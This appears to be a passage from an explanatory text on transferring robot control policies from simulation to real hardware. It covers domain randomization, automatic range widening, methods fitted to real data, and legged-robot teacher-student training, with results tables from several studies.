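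The policy therefore received only the positions of the fingertips, the position of the block and the rotation still needed to reach the target. The team accidentally left out the block's current orientation, but found that this made little difference. The policy also commanded changes to the current joint angles, because the absolute angles were unreliable.

Training also used the missing information in a second network, the value network, which predicts the return from a given state and so helps to judge the policy's actions. This network runs only in simulation, so the team could give it exact joint angles and velocities.

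Leaving out a sensor avoids one part of the reality gap, but the policy loses the information that sensor could have provided. Some recent projects give the policy touch. *DexMani* (2026) adds noise to simulated forces and then reduces them to contact or no contact. It reduces the real hand's readings in the same way so that the signals match. *Beyond Binary* (2026) keeps the direction and strength of the force. In a fifth of cases, it perturbs the direction by up to 0.1 radians and the strength by up to 10%. It also delays contact readings by 50 to 100 ms.

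### Which randomizations the hand needed

To see how much the randomizations mattered, Andrychowicz's team trained separate policies with groups of them left out. They ran each policy ten times on the real hand and counted consecutive rotations. They alternated between the first five policies in the table in case the hand changed during the tests. They ran the two policies that used cameras at another time.

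| Randomizations in training | Median | All ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 45, 35, 23, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 1 |
| No physics randomization | 2 | 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| No imitated effects | 2 | 16, 7, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| None | 0 | 6, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All, block tracked by cameras | 11.5 | 46, 28, 26, 15, 13, 10, 8, 3, 2, 1 |
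| No observation noise, block tracked by cameras | 3.5 | 20, 12, 11, 6, 5, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 |

Results varied widely between trials. The same policy managed 50 rotations in one trial and dropped the block after one in another. Much of this spread comes from counting rotations until the first failure. If a hand fails with the same probability f at every rotation, it completes (1 − f)/f rotations on average, with a standard deviation of about the same size. The fully randomized policy averaged 18.8 rotations, which implies a failure rate of about 5% per rotation. Chance alone would then produce a standard deviation of 19, and the measured value was 17.

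By the same calculation, the failure rate was about 22% without physics randomization, also 22% without the imitated effects, and 48% without any randomization. These differences are too large to attribute to bad luck in ten trials. The team trained only one policy for each row, though they report that training was very stable. The policy needed both varied physics and imitated effects, since removing either one eliminated most of the gain.

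Ten trials are too few to distinguish the failure rates with and without observation noise, 5% and 6%. The team attributes the similarity to the high precision of motion capture. When a neural network instead estimated the block's position and orientation from three ordinary cameras, training without observation noise reduced the median from 11.5 to 3.5. The network's average position error on real images was 9.3 mm, more than the noise in training, yet the policy worked almost as well as it did with motion capture.

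Even the best policy did far worse on the real hand than in simulation, where its median was 50, the maximum. The most common failure was dropping the block while the wrist tilted down. A policy trained with that wrist joint locked had a median of 28.5 on the real hand, a bigger improvement than adding observation noise had made. The method worked less well with other shapes, reaching a median of 5 with an eight-sided prism and hardly working at all with a ball. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same block policy again the following year, after changes to the hand, its median was 2.

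Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience in the plain simulator, and reaching the same performance with all randomizations took about 100. The team generated roughly two simulated years per hour on 6,144 processor cores, so training time rose from 1.5 hours to 50. Most of the 50 hours went into making the policy robust to different physics.

### Could random pushes be enough?

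Tuning dozens of ranges is also laborious. *Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) tested a simpler method on a real seven-jointed arm with three tasks: reaching a point, pushing a puck to a goal, and tilting a plate so that an object slides to a mark. Randomizing the physics meant setting between 31 and 67 parameters. The simpler method left the physics fixed and applied random forces to everything in the simulator that can move, which required setting only 7 to 13 ranges.

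For policies without memory, the numbers of successes on the real arm were:

| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 4 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 0 of 7 |
| Randomized parameters | 13 of 21 | 7 of 21 | 0 of 7 |
| Random forces only | 18 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 1 of 7 |

Setting the random forces took a few hours, compared with several days for the parameters. Valassakis and colleagues conclude that random forces are at least as effective when time for tuning is limited, and complain that published accounts of successes tend to understate the engineering involved.

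This comparison may understate the value of randomized parameters, because the policy trained with them succeeded in only 55% of its simulated pushes and might have caught up with more training or better ranges. On the hand, the policy trained without physics randomization still experienced random forces, but it managed a median of only 2 rotations. Those forces were small and rare, however, and nobody tested stronger ones. Random forces are a sensible first thing to try, particularly on simple tasks, but there is little evidence that they can replace varied physics in delicate tasks such as turning a block.

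### Memory as identification

Both OpenAI projects gave the policy memory because, if friction and mass stay fixed for a whole episode, what happens early in the episode contains information about them.

Suppose the sliding box is on either a slippery floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3 or a rough one with 0.5, and the robot first gives it a gentle push that starts it moving at 1 m/s. The box slides 17 cm on the slippery floor and 10 cm on the rough one, so a policy that remembers the push could tell which floor it is on. If the mark is another 24 cm away, the second push should start the box at 1.19 m/s on the slippery floor and 1.53 m/s on the rough one. A policy without memory sees only that the box is 24 cm from the mark, so it again has to compromise between the two speeds.

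In general, what the robot has seen makes some simulators more likely than others. If the policy observes the full state s, then after t steps the probability of a simulator ξ is

$$p(\xi \mid h_t) \;\propto\; p(\xi)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1} p(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k,\xi),$$

where h_t is the history of states and actions. The distribution starts as the designers' randomization range and narrows around the simulators that explain what has happened. The best possible policy for the randomized objective acts on this narrower distribution. Nobody programs the calculation into the network. Training favours any summary of the past that raises the return, and the hidden state gives the network somewhere to keep it. Peng and colleagues describe this as implicit system identification.

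The parameters can also be estimated explicitly, with one network that infers them from recent history and another that acts on the estimates. Peng objects that designers must then decide in advance which parameters matter. Valassakis and colleagues built such a system and found that its estimates were off by 11 to 13% of the range even in simulation. The policy failed at reaching, and on the pushing task it behaved too dangerously to run in full. They point out that different combinations of parameters can produce the same motion, so the history may not be enough to identify them. Related methods have since become important in walking robots.

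When trained with all randomizations, the policy with memory had a median of 13 rotations on the robot hand. Two versions without memory had medians of 3.5 and 3, and they often got stuck and ran out of time. In the simulator without randomizations, a memoryless policy learned just as well and just as fast, so the randomizations made memory useful.

That alone does not prove that the policy was identifying the physics, because memory also helps to average out noise, bridge the seconds when a marker disappears, and estimate speeds, which the policy did not receive. The team therefore tested whether the hidden state contained information about the physics. After five seconds of simulated handling, they could predict from it whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing, even though no block differed from the standard size by more than 5%.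 The hidden state therefore contained information about the block's size, but this test does not show how much the policy used it. The team also suspected that some drops early in a trial happened because the policy had misjudged the conditions.

In the experiments of Valassakis and colleagues, policies with memory mostly did worse than those without. With randomized parameters, the policy with memory reached the target in 99% of simulated attempts but only 14% of real ones, compared with 62% for the memoryless policy. They suggest that the episodes were too short for the policy to learn much about its surroundings, or that their networks needed more tuning. Short episodes can't be the whole explanation, because theirs lasted six to eight seconds and Peng's training episodes lasted only about four. A network with memory may also have more ways to fit patterns that exist only in the simulator.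 Akkaya and colleagues hypothesize that a network with memory learns to adapt only when the randomization is too broad for it to memorize a separate solution for each simulator.

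## Choosing how widely to randomize

A randomization range can exclude the real conditions, or it can be too wide. Suppose again that a robot has a single push to slide a box 0.41 m and cannot tell how slippery the floor is, and that the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.3. If designers train on frictions from 0.4 to 0.6, the push that minimizes the worst miss in training sends the box 24 cm too far on the real floor. Training on 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the error to 10 cm. If they train on everything from 0.1 to 1 to be safe, the best compromise is a weak push of 1.2 m/s, which leaves the box 16 cm short on the real floor and can miss by 33 cm on others.

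Wide randomization hurts a policy less if it can adapt as it runs, but the policy still has to learn to handle every simulator in the range, which is why randomization lengthened the training of the 2018 block policy so much. A range can also be so wide that it includes simulators in which no policy could succeed. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a motorized cart that must hold its position on a slope. If the motor's maximum force is half the cart's weight, no controller can hold the cart on a frictionless slope steeper than 30°, so practice on steeper slopes is wasted.

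Designers have mostly found intermediate ranges by trial and error. They train a policy, watch it fail on the robot, adjust the ranges and train again. This took months for the 2018 hand.

### Automatic domain randomization

Akkaya and colleagues replaced this manual tuning with a procedure called automatic domain randomization. Each parameter has a lower and an upper limit, and the simulator draws its value evenly between the two. For the control policy, both limits start at the value measured on the real hand, so training begins in a single calibrated simulator. The procedure then repeats these steps:

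1. Pick one parameter at random, and pick either its lower or its upper limit.
2. Set the parameter to exactly that limit and draw all the other parameters from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy in this simulator and record how many times in a row it succeeds.
4. After 240 such results for the same limit, take their average. If it is at least 20 successes, move the limit outwards by a small step. If it is 10 or fewer, move it inwards. Otherwise leave it alone.

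About half of the simulated episodes test a limit in this way, and the other half draw every parameter from its range as usual. The policy trains on both.

Testing at the limits of the ranges shows which parameter is causing trouble. If the policy copes with a heavy block but not with a slippery one, the upper limit on mass keeps rising while the lower limit on friction doesn't move. The gradual widening also makes training harder as the policy improves. To see whether this progression mattered, Akkaya's team took four sets of ranges that the procedure had reached and trained new policies from scratch on each, keeping the ranges fixed. All four learned more slowly than the policy whose ranges grew, and learning was slower with wider fixed ranges. This test took place entirely in simulation.

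The procedure can only widen parameters that the simulator has. For effects that nobody had modelled, the team added a second neural network with random weights, redrawn for every episode. It observes the hand and the cube and outputs its own motor commands, and the simulator executes a blend,

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{random}}.$$

The resulting disturbance, unlike ordinary noise, depends on the situation, so a finger might always bend too far in one position and not far enough in another. The automatic procedure sets the range of α as it does the other ranges. The team also tried training the second network to be an effective opponent, but random networks gave better transfer between simulators. The team thinks this is because random networks are more varied.

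### Measuring breadth

To compare ranges, Akkaya's team defined a measure of breadth. If parameter i has limits φᵢᴸ and φᵢᴴ and there are d parameters, the entropy of the randomization is

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\right).$$

This measure is the average logarithm of the range widths, in nats per dimension. A width of 1, in the units in which the procedure samples, contributes 0, and narrower ranges contribute negative amounts. The 2018 ranges scored at most −0.348, and the widest automatic ranges for the same task scored 0.393. The difference is at least 0.741, and e^0.741 is about 2.1, so the typical parameter's range was at least about 2.1 times as wide. These factors multiply across parameters, so with 50 parameters the widest automatic ranges would cover a volume about 10^16 times as large.

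The measure has two weaknesses. It counts all parameters equally, whether or not they make the task harder, so a very wide range for an irrelevant parameter raises the score. The value for the manual ranges is also indirect, because the team got it by freezing the policy trained on them and letting the procedure widen its ranges until they stopped changing.

### The block again

Akkaya's team tested the procedure on the 2018 block-turning task, again with ten trials per policy. The simulation scores below come from a separate set of simulators, randomized much as in 2018.

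| Ranges | Training time | Entropy | Mean in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 13.8 days | −0.348 or less | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic, small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, XL | months | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
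| Automatic, XXL | months | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The fairest comparison is between the policy trained on the manual ranges and the one trained on the large automatic ranges, because they had the same network, training settings and training time. The manual policy did slightly better in simulation, but the automatic policy made five times as many rotations on the real hand. Success within the manual ranges was evidently a poor predictor of success on the robot.

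The best policy completed all 50 rotations in four of its ten trials. It failed on about 2% of attempted rotations, against 27% for the policy trained with manual ranges. But the XL and XXL policies also trained for months on more computers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of wider ranges from that of extra training.

The manual ranges were also at a disadvantage because the team had tuned them to the 2018 hand and did not retune them when the hand changed. When the team reran the 2018 policy on the new setup, its median fell from 13 rotations to 2, and it failed on about 20% of rotations instead of 5%. Akkaya's team attributes this to changes in both the hardware and the simulation, but changing the simulation could not have affected a finished policy on a real hand, so the cause must be the physical setup or the software that runs it. The policy had looked robust, but its robustness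 was limited to its ranges and to one particular hand. The hardware changes look minor. The team had extended the rubber on the fingertips to improve grip, moved some cables inside the fingers, fitted a larger pulley in the wrist, upgraded the tendon tensioners and reset the maximum force of each motor by hand.

### Solving a Rubik's Cube

The same hand then had to solve a Rubik's Cube. Ordinary software computed the sequence of moves, and the policy controlled the fingers to execute them. A move was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip of the whole cube to bring a different face to the top.

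The cube is much harder to simulate than a block. The team modelled it as 26 separate pieces that could move relative to one another in 66 ways. The simulated cube jammed too easily when its pieces had sharp corners, so the team bevelled the edges. They set the remaining physical values only roughly, to give the automatic procedure a plausible starting point.

In each test, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it by following a fixed random sequence. Scrambling is as difficult as solving and easier to set up correctly. The sequence had 43 moves, made up of 26 turns and 17 flips. A trial ended if the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one move or completed 50 moves.

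| Ranges | How the policy knew the face angles | Mean moves | Reached half (22 moves) | Completed all 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 2 weeks | sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, 2 weeks | sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, XL | sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic, XXL | sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
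| Automatic, XXL | cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The best policy solved a fully scrambled cube in two of ten trials, and only with sensors inside the cube. It failed on about 3% of moves, which gives a 28% chance of making 43 moves in a row. With cameras alone, it failed on about 7% of moves, which lowers the chance to 4%. The hand was better at single moves than the solve rates suggest, and it could often correct errors by turning a wrongly turned face back. The team also saw the hand make some moves while wearing a rubber glove, but did not measure this. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

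The final ranges were far wider than any uncertainty about the real setup. For the cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and edge length from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, although gravity on Earth is close to 9.8 m/s² everywhere and a ruler can measure the cube to within a millimetre. The procedure widens a range because the policy can handle the added variation, regardless of the real robot's values.

Akkaya and colleagues hypothesize that a policy with memory learns to adapt only when the randomization is very broad, so practice under impossible gravity may help. To check that the policy was adapting, they ran 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips. Flips took about 5.6 seconds at first and later settled at about 4 seconds. When the team wiped the policy's memory after the tenth flip, the policy slowed down again for a while, although the simulated physics had not changed. When they changed the physics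 but kept the memory, the policy slowed down and also dropped the cube more often, probably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old conditions.

### The same idea on a cheaper hand

In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) repeated the block task with different hardware and another physics engine. They replaced the Shadow hand with the four-fingered Allegro Hand, which has motors instead of tendons and costs about a tenth as much, and they replaced motion capture with three ordinary cameras. The controller trained for two and a half days on eight graphics processors.

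They used a version of automatic randomization that starts from best guesses or measured ranges and tests a limit in 40% of the simulators. Some of the ranges that it reached were:

| Parameter | Initial range | Final range |
|---|---|---|
| Friction of the cube, relative to default | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 1.60 |
| Friction of the hand, relative to default | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.54 to 1.58 |
| Maximum motor effort, relative to default | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 2.49 |
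| Chance that a command arrives late | 0 to 5% | 0 to 31% |
| Steps between camera updates | 1 | 1 to 6 |
| Delay of every command in an episode | 0 | 0 to 1.5 steps |
| Influence of the random network (α) | 0 | 0 to 0.16 |

The upper limit on motor effort more than doubled, but the lower limit did not move, presumably because weak motors make the task much harder. The cube's friction went almost to zero. The masses and sizes stayed within their initial ranges because the simulator could not change them during training.

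Handa's team tested the automatic and manual ranges in ten trials on each of three days, since temperature, lighting and wear change from day to day. They did not limit the number of rotations.

| Ranges | Mean on each day | Median on each day | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 27.8, 26.6, 20.8 | 14, 20.5, 12 | 112 |
| Manual | 14.8, 11.9, 10.0 | 14.5, 9.5, 9.5 | 35 |

Over all 30 trials, the failure rate was about 4% per rotation with automatic ranges and 8% with manual ones. This gap is smaller than in Akkaya's comparison, probably in large part because the manual ranges here were the ones for the hand being tested. On the first day, the medians were nearly equal. Policies trained with manual ranges also sometimes got stuck with the cube in one position, while those trained with automatic ranges usually recovered.

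Wider randomization also had drawbacks. The policy trained with automatic ranges tended to cage the cube in its fingers, which hid the faces from the cameras, and it moved slightly less smoothly than the best manual policy. Neither policy performed as well on the real hand as in simulation. The manual policy averaged 35 rotations in simulation and at most 15 on any day on the hand.

Handa and colleagues also found that policies trained on the same ranges, but from different random starting weights, performed quite differently on the real hand, even when they scored alike in simulation. This complicates all such comparisons, because most published ones, including Akkaya's, test only one policy per set of ranges. Another complication they note is that the automatic procedure tests one parameter at a time and ignores combinations. If the friction range happens to widen first, the policy specializes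 in coping with friction, and this may stop the delay range from widening later. Running the procedure separately on each of the eight processors, which gave eight sets of ranges, partly made up for this.

### Maximizing entropy directly

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues object that the automatic procedure wastes data, because each test result bears on just one limit of one parameter. Their alternative, DORAEMON, turns the same idea into an explicit optimization problem. The designers define what counts as success in an episode, and training looks for the broadest distribution over simulators on which the policy still succeeds often enough:

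$$\max_{\theta,\,\phi}\ \mathcal{H}(p_\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{success}\mid\theta,p_\phi)\ \ge\ \alpha .$$

φ describes the distribution, θ describes the policy, and α is the required success rate, usually 0.5. This α is unrelated to the α of the random network. The method alternates between improving the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning and adjusting φ, with a limit on how far φ may move at once.

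To predict the success rate on a new distribution, the method reuses the training episodes and weights each by how much more or less likely its simulator parameters are under the new distribution than under the old one. An episode on a slippery floor counts double if the new distribution produces such floors twice as often. Every episode therefore contributes to the estimate for every parameter. If the success rate falls below α, the method narrows the distribution again.

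In the real-world test, a seven-jointed arm had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. The box's centre of mass was off to one side by an unknown amount, so a push through the middle would turn it. The team randomized 17 parameters and ran each method 30 times on the real arm.

| Training | Successes | Mean final distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 4 of 30 | 8.1 cm |
| Widest ranges from the start | 0 of 30 | 23.3 cm |
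| Automatic domain randomization | 8 of 30 | 4.2 cm |
| Growth towards a fixed reference range (LSDR) | 14 of 30 | 7.4 cm |
| DORAEMON | 18 of 30 | 2.7 cm |

Training on the widest ranges from the start was worse than no randomization. The resulting policies succeeded in only 0.02% of simulated episodes, so they had not learned the task. DORAEMON's advantage over the second-best method could be due to chance. Automatic randomization probably did badly because its ranges grew slowly and training ended too early. Akkaya's team had far more computing power, but for a laboratory with a few processors, efficiency matters most.

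### Fitting the ranges to real data

Neither automatic method needs data from the real robot, except for any calibration that sets the starting point. Other methods use a little real data to decide where the ranges should lie.

*Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) introduced SimOpt, which repeatedly adjusts the distribution of simulator parameters using data from the real robot. In each round, it trains a policy on the current distribution, then runs that policy on the robot and in many simulators drawn from the distribution. It compares the recorded movements and shifts the distribution towards the simulators that best match the robot. Each shift has to be small, because the policy was trained on the old distribution and may behave erratically far outside it.

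*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) presented BayRn, a method that chooses randomization ranges based on the policy's return on the real robot, not on how well simulated and real movements match. After each real test, it uses a statistical model to predict the return for untried ranges and choose the next ones. BayRn solved two real-robot tasks, with a higher median return and less variation than the methods it was compared with. It can find ranges that work even if they are physically wrong, but it requires computing the reward on the real robot.

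*DROPO* (2022) uses existing recordings, such as those of a person guiding the arm by hand, so it needs no new policy runs on the robot. It finds the distribution of simulator parameters that makes the recorded movements most probable, estimating both the centre and the spread of each parameter from the data.

*Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues, 2023) compared the three methods and a fourth, DROID, on four simulated walking and hopping robots. A second simulator with hidden parameter values stood in for the real robot. Each method received at most five recordings of 200 steps, about ten seconds of movement in total. When only the parameter values were unknown, SimOpt solved all four tasks within five recordings, and DROPO needed only one. BayRn did well on the simplest robot, which had four unknown parameters, but struggled with eight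 or more.

SimOpt collects its data with its own half-trained policies, so a bad policy produces bad data, which makes the next distribution worse. DROID replays the recorded actions in simulation from beginning to end, and small errors accumulate until the simulated robot falls over and the comparison with the recording is meaningless. DROPO avoids this by resetting the simulator to the recorded state during the replay, which requires measuring the robot's complete state. DROID also tended to shrink its ranges almost to zero width, leaving system identification with little randomization.

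In a harder version of the test, the benchmark fixed some parameters at values 20% too low, so the methods could not correct them. DROPO performed best overall, and SimOpt failed on the humanoid, the most complex robot. The simulator still included the effects that these parameters control, although the benchmark paper calls the errors unmodelled phenomena. The test did not cover mechanisms missing from the simulator.

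### Measuring or widening

If real data can set the ranges, it may be better to measure more and randomize less. Rizvi and Tomar (2026) tested this idea in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, using a simulated pendulum that a weak motor has to swing up and balance. A simulator with a mass of 2 and a length of 1.5 stood in for the real pendulum, and the initial guess for both values was 1. Before training, they made 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 test runs with random motor commands and noisy speed readings, then chose the mass and length that best fit the results. They trained policies with no randomization or with ranges of up to 50% either side of the estimate, ten times for each combination.

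The return is always negative on this task, and closer to zero is better.

| Training | Mean return on the hidden pendulum |
|---|---|
| Initial guess, no randomization | −771 |
| Mass and length both from 0.3 to 3.0, no measurement | −749 |
| 5 test runs, no randomization | about −420 |
| 10 test runs, no randomization | −344 |
| 50 test runs, no randomization | −337 |

Ten test runs closed 98% of the gap between the initial guess and the best result. Randomizing over a wide range did no better than using the wrong guess, even though the range included the true pendulum's parameters. Once any measurements were available, randomizing around the estimate reduced performance, and the widest band lowered it by 165 to 198 points.

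The ranking held at other noise levels and for other hidden pendulums, but the number of runs needed rose with the noise, from about five at half the noise to nearly fifty at twice the noise. Without measurements, a wider band did help when the true pendulum was very far from the guess.

Wider ranges did improve transfer for the robot hands. The main difference is that the pendulum simulator had no missing physics. It used the same equations as the hidden pendulum, and only two parameters were unknown, so measurement could make the two almost identical. Measurement could not do that for the Shadow hand, because even the best-fitting parameter values would leave out some of its mechanics. A policy trained on many inaccurate simulated hands at least has practice adjusting to an unfamiliar one. Rizvi and Tomar also limit their result to simulators with the correct equations. They expect wide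 randomization to matter more when the equations are wrong, but they did not test this.

The policies also differed. Both hand projects gave their policies memory and widened the ranges over days or months of training. The pendulum policies trained for 75,000 steps on fixed ranges, apparently without memory, and Rizvi and Tomar concede that the wide-range policies may have needed more training. Their wide-range result resembles the failure of the arm that trained on the widest ranges from the start. Both results show that training on a wide, fixed range from the start is a poor way to make a policy robust, but they don't show that wide ranges are useless.

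The hand projects, which offer the strongest case for wide ranges, also relied on measurement. Akkaya's team first improved the simulator by adding a tendon that couples the finger joints and refitting the joint parameters to recordings of the real hand. They then started randomization from calibrated values. They tested the new simulator's effect on the real hand, using a simplified cube in which only two faces could turn. The policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 turns, and the policy trained in the new one averaged 14.3.

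None of these experiments varied measurement and randomization width independently on a real robot, so how to divide effort between them remains a matter of judgement. Quantities such as mass and length are easy to measure and stay constant, so it makes sense to measure them first. Wide ranges are more useful for parameters that stand in for physics the simulator omits, and for those that change after measurement as joints wear, cables loosen or fingertip rubber is replaced.

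## Legged robots that infer the ground from their own motion

Engineers can weigh a robot's legs and test its motors in a laboratory, but they cannot measure in advance the ground it will walk on outdoors, which may change from concrete to wet leaves within a second. Cameras do not reliably show how slippery or soft a surface is, and snow or tall grass hides the ground. Many walking robots therefore rely on proprioception, the sensing of their own bodies. Encoders read the joint angles, and an inertial measurement unit reads the tilt and rotation of the trunk. A policy that receives only these readings has to infer what the robot is standing on from the way its legs move.

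### What designers randomize for walking

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained the Minitaur, a four-legged robot about half a metre long with eight motors, to trot and gallop on flat floors. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot with twelve motors, to walk on rough ground outdoors.

| Parameter | Tan and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
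|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.05 to 4.5 |
| Mass | 80 to 120% of the measured value | 0 to 6 kg of payload |
| Motor strength | 80 to 120% | 90 to 110% |
| Delay | 0 to 40 ms | not varied |
| Battery voltage | 14 to 16.8 V | not varied |
| Terrain | flat | randomly generated bumps |
| Pushes | 130 to 220 N for 0.06 s, every 1.2 s | none |

Tan's team took a Minitaur apart, weighed the pieces, and set most ranges to the measured value plus a small margin. They could only estimate inertia, so they gave it a wider range of 50 to 150% of the estimate. Their friction range covers rubber feet on various carpets. Kumar's team did no such calibration and used much wider ranges. Their friction range runs from almost frictionless to more than four times the coefficient of rubber on concrete, which is about 1. They used uneven terrain instead of pushes to make the robot lift its feet and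 keep its balance.

Because a walking robot moves from one surface to another, Kumar's team redrew the parameters within each episode, with a 0.4% probability at each time step, or about once every 2.5 seconds.

### Learning how the motors behave

Randomizing motor strength does not help much if the simulated motor works on the wrong principle. Tan's team found this with the position control built into their physics engine, which sets each motor so that the joint meets its target at the end of the time step. Real motors can only react to the error they have now, so settings that are stable in the simulator can make a real leg oscillate. The team replaced the built-in control with the standard equation for an ideal electric motor,

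$$\tau = K_t\,\frac{V - K_t\,\omega}{R},$$

where τ is the torque, V the applied voltage, ω the motor's speed, R its electrical resistance and K_t a constant from the data sheet. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, so its torque falls as it speeds up. Even with this equation, the real Minitaur often sank to the floor or failed to lift its feet under a controller that worked in simulation. The torque of a real motor levels off at high currents, and the equation leaves this out. The team added a correction curve, and the simulated motor then followed the real one closely.

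They also measured delay by sending a motor a very short voltage spike and timing how long the sensors took to report movement. For the computer that ran the policy, the delay was typically 15 to 19 ms.

Tan's team trained 100 controllers with each training method and ran the three with the highest simulated returns on the robot, three times each. Controllers trained with the original motor model and no delay did well in simulation but badly on the robot, and adding random pushes during training did not fix this. When the team corrected the motor model and added the delay, returns in simulation and reality were similar. Leaving out either correction made the controllers fail.

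Controllers trained in the corrected simulator lost even less of their return on the real robot when training included varied physics and pushes. In simulation, these controllers had a lower average return than those trained without randomization, but their return varied less across conditions. Tan's team concluded that designers should randomize only when they need to.

Controllers also transferred better when they received only four readings (the body's roll and pitch, and how fast each was changing) than when they received the eight motor angles as well. Combining the smaller set of readings with randomization gave the best result, with the robot trotting more than three metres without falling in all nine runs.

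The Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, which makes them relatively easy to describe with equations. The ANYmal, a robot the size of a medium dog, drives each joint through a spring, and an existing model of this mechanism has nearly a hundred parameters. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) instead trained a small neural network to model the motor. To collect data, they made the robot's feet trace waves of varying size and speed, touching and leaving the floor, while someone disturbed it by hand. Less than four minutes of data, recorded 400 times a second at all twelve joints, gave over a million samples. The network takes a joint's speed and its distance from its target position, now and 10 and 20 ms ago, and outputs the torque. On recordings of the robot walking, its typical error was 0.97 Nm, compared with 5.74 Nm for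 a model that assumes the motor delivers every command instantly.

The team trained three policies in the same way, one with the learned motor, one with the ideal motor, and one with a motor model that they had built from equations and tuned by hand for more than a week. With the ideal-motor and hand-tuned policies, the real robot's legs shook violently and it fell before completing a single step. With the learned-motor policy, it followed speed commands for five minutes without failing. The team also trained two more policies with the learned motor. With one, the robot ran at 1.5 m/s, beating its previous record of 1.2 m/s. With the other, it got up from all nine fallen positions the team tried.

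A motor network goes further than ordinary system identification because it adds a missing mechanism to the simulator without anyone writing the equations. This works for motors because engineers can record them for as long as they need, but they cannot record every patch of ground the robot might cross.

Hwangbo's team also randomized the robot's body, using 30 versions whose masses varied by up to 15% and whose joint positions and centres of mass varied by up to 2 cm. Their policies kept working for more than three months, despite equipment changes of about 2 kg and a new drive with a spring three times as stiff as the original.

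### A teacher that sees the ground and a student that feels it

Hwangbo's robot walked only on flat laboratory floors. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-stage method for rough ground. The team had first tried to train a blind policy with memory directly by reinforcement learning, but it did not learn to climb slopes or step over edges. The reward gave too little guidance for a network that also had to infer the terrain from its joint readings. The team therefore separated learning to walk from learning to sense the ground.

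In the first stage, reinforcement learning trains a teacher policy that exists only in simulation. Besides the robot's ordinary readings, the teacher receives exact information that no real robot has:

- the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, and its slope under the foot;
- the friction under each foot;
- which parts of the legs are touching something, and how hard the feet press on the ground;
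- any outside force on the body.

One part of the teacher's network compresses this information into a short list of numbers, l̄, and another part combines l̄ with the ordinary readings to compute the action ā.

In the second stage, a student policy learns to copy the teacher without the privileged information. Its inputs are the robot's ordinary readings and a record of the last 100 sets of readings, covering two seconds. The student's network computes its own list l from the record and its own action a, and training minimizes

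$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar a - a\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar l - l\rVert^2 .$$

The second term trains the student to reproduce the teacher's description of the ground from the last two seconds of its own motion. Without this term, the student did about as well on slopes but worse on steps. During this stage, the student controls the simulated robot, and the teacher only supplies the target output for each situation the student reaches. If the teacher controlled the robot, the student would see only good walking and would never learn to recover from its own stumbles.

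The teacher took about 12 hours to train on a desktop computer, and the student about 4. Each leg had a built-in stepping motion that the network could speed up, slow down or shift, so the policies did not have to learn to step from scratch.

The simulated ground consisted of hills, slippery hills, fields of square steps, and stairs. Training matched the difficulty to the policy's progress, as in the automatic randomization used for robot hands. It favoured terrains on which the robot moved in the commanded direction at more than 0.2 m/s between 50% and 90% of the time. Teacher policies trained on terrain sampled uniformly from the whole range did worse.

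On plain slopes, a student that remembered one set of readings did about as well as one that remembered 100. On steps, students with longer memories got over higher edges, and the difference was greatest when the hind legs reached the step. In one recording, the left front foot hit a step, and the joint readings from the collision still affected how high the policy raised that foot more than a second later. Although nobody had programmed it to, the real robot raised its front feet to as much as 22.5 cm after hitting an edge, compared with about 13 cm on flat ground. This was high enough to clear a 16.8 cm step.

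To see what the student had inferred, Lee's team trained another network to reconstruct the teacher's privileged information from the student's internal activations, much as OpenAI's researchers had read a block's size from the memory of their hand controller. When the robot walked onto a wet whiteboard, the reconstructed friction dropped as soon as the first foot slipped. It rose again about two seconds after the robot left the board, presumably because the student's two-second record no longer included the slips.

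### Estimating only what the robot needs

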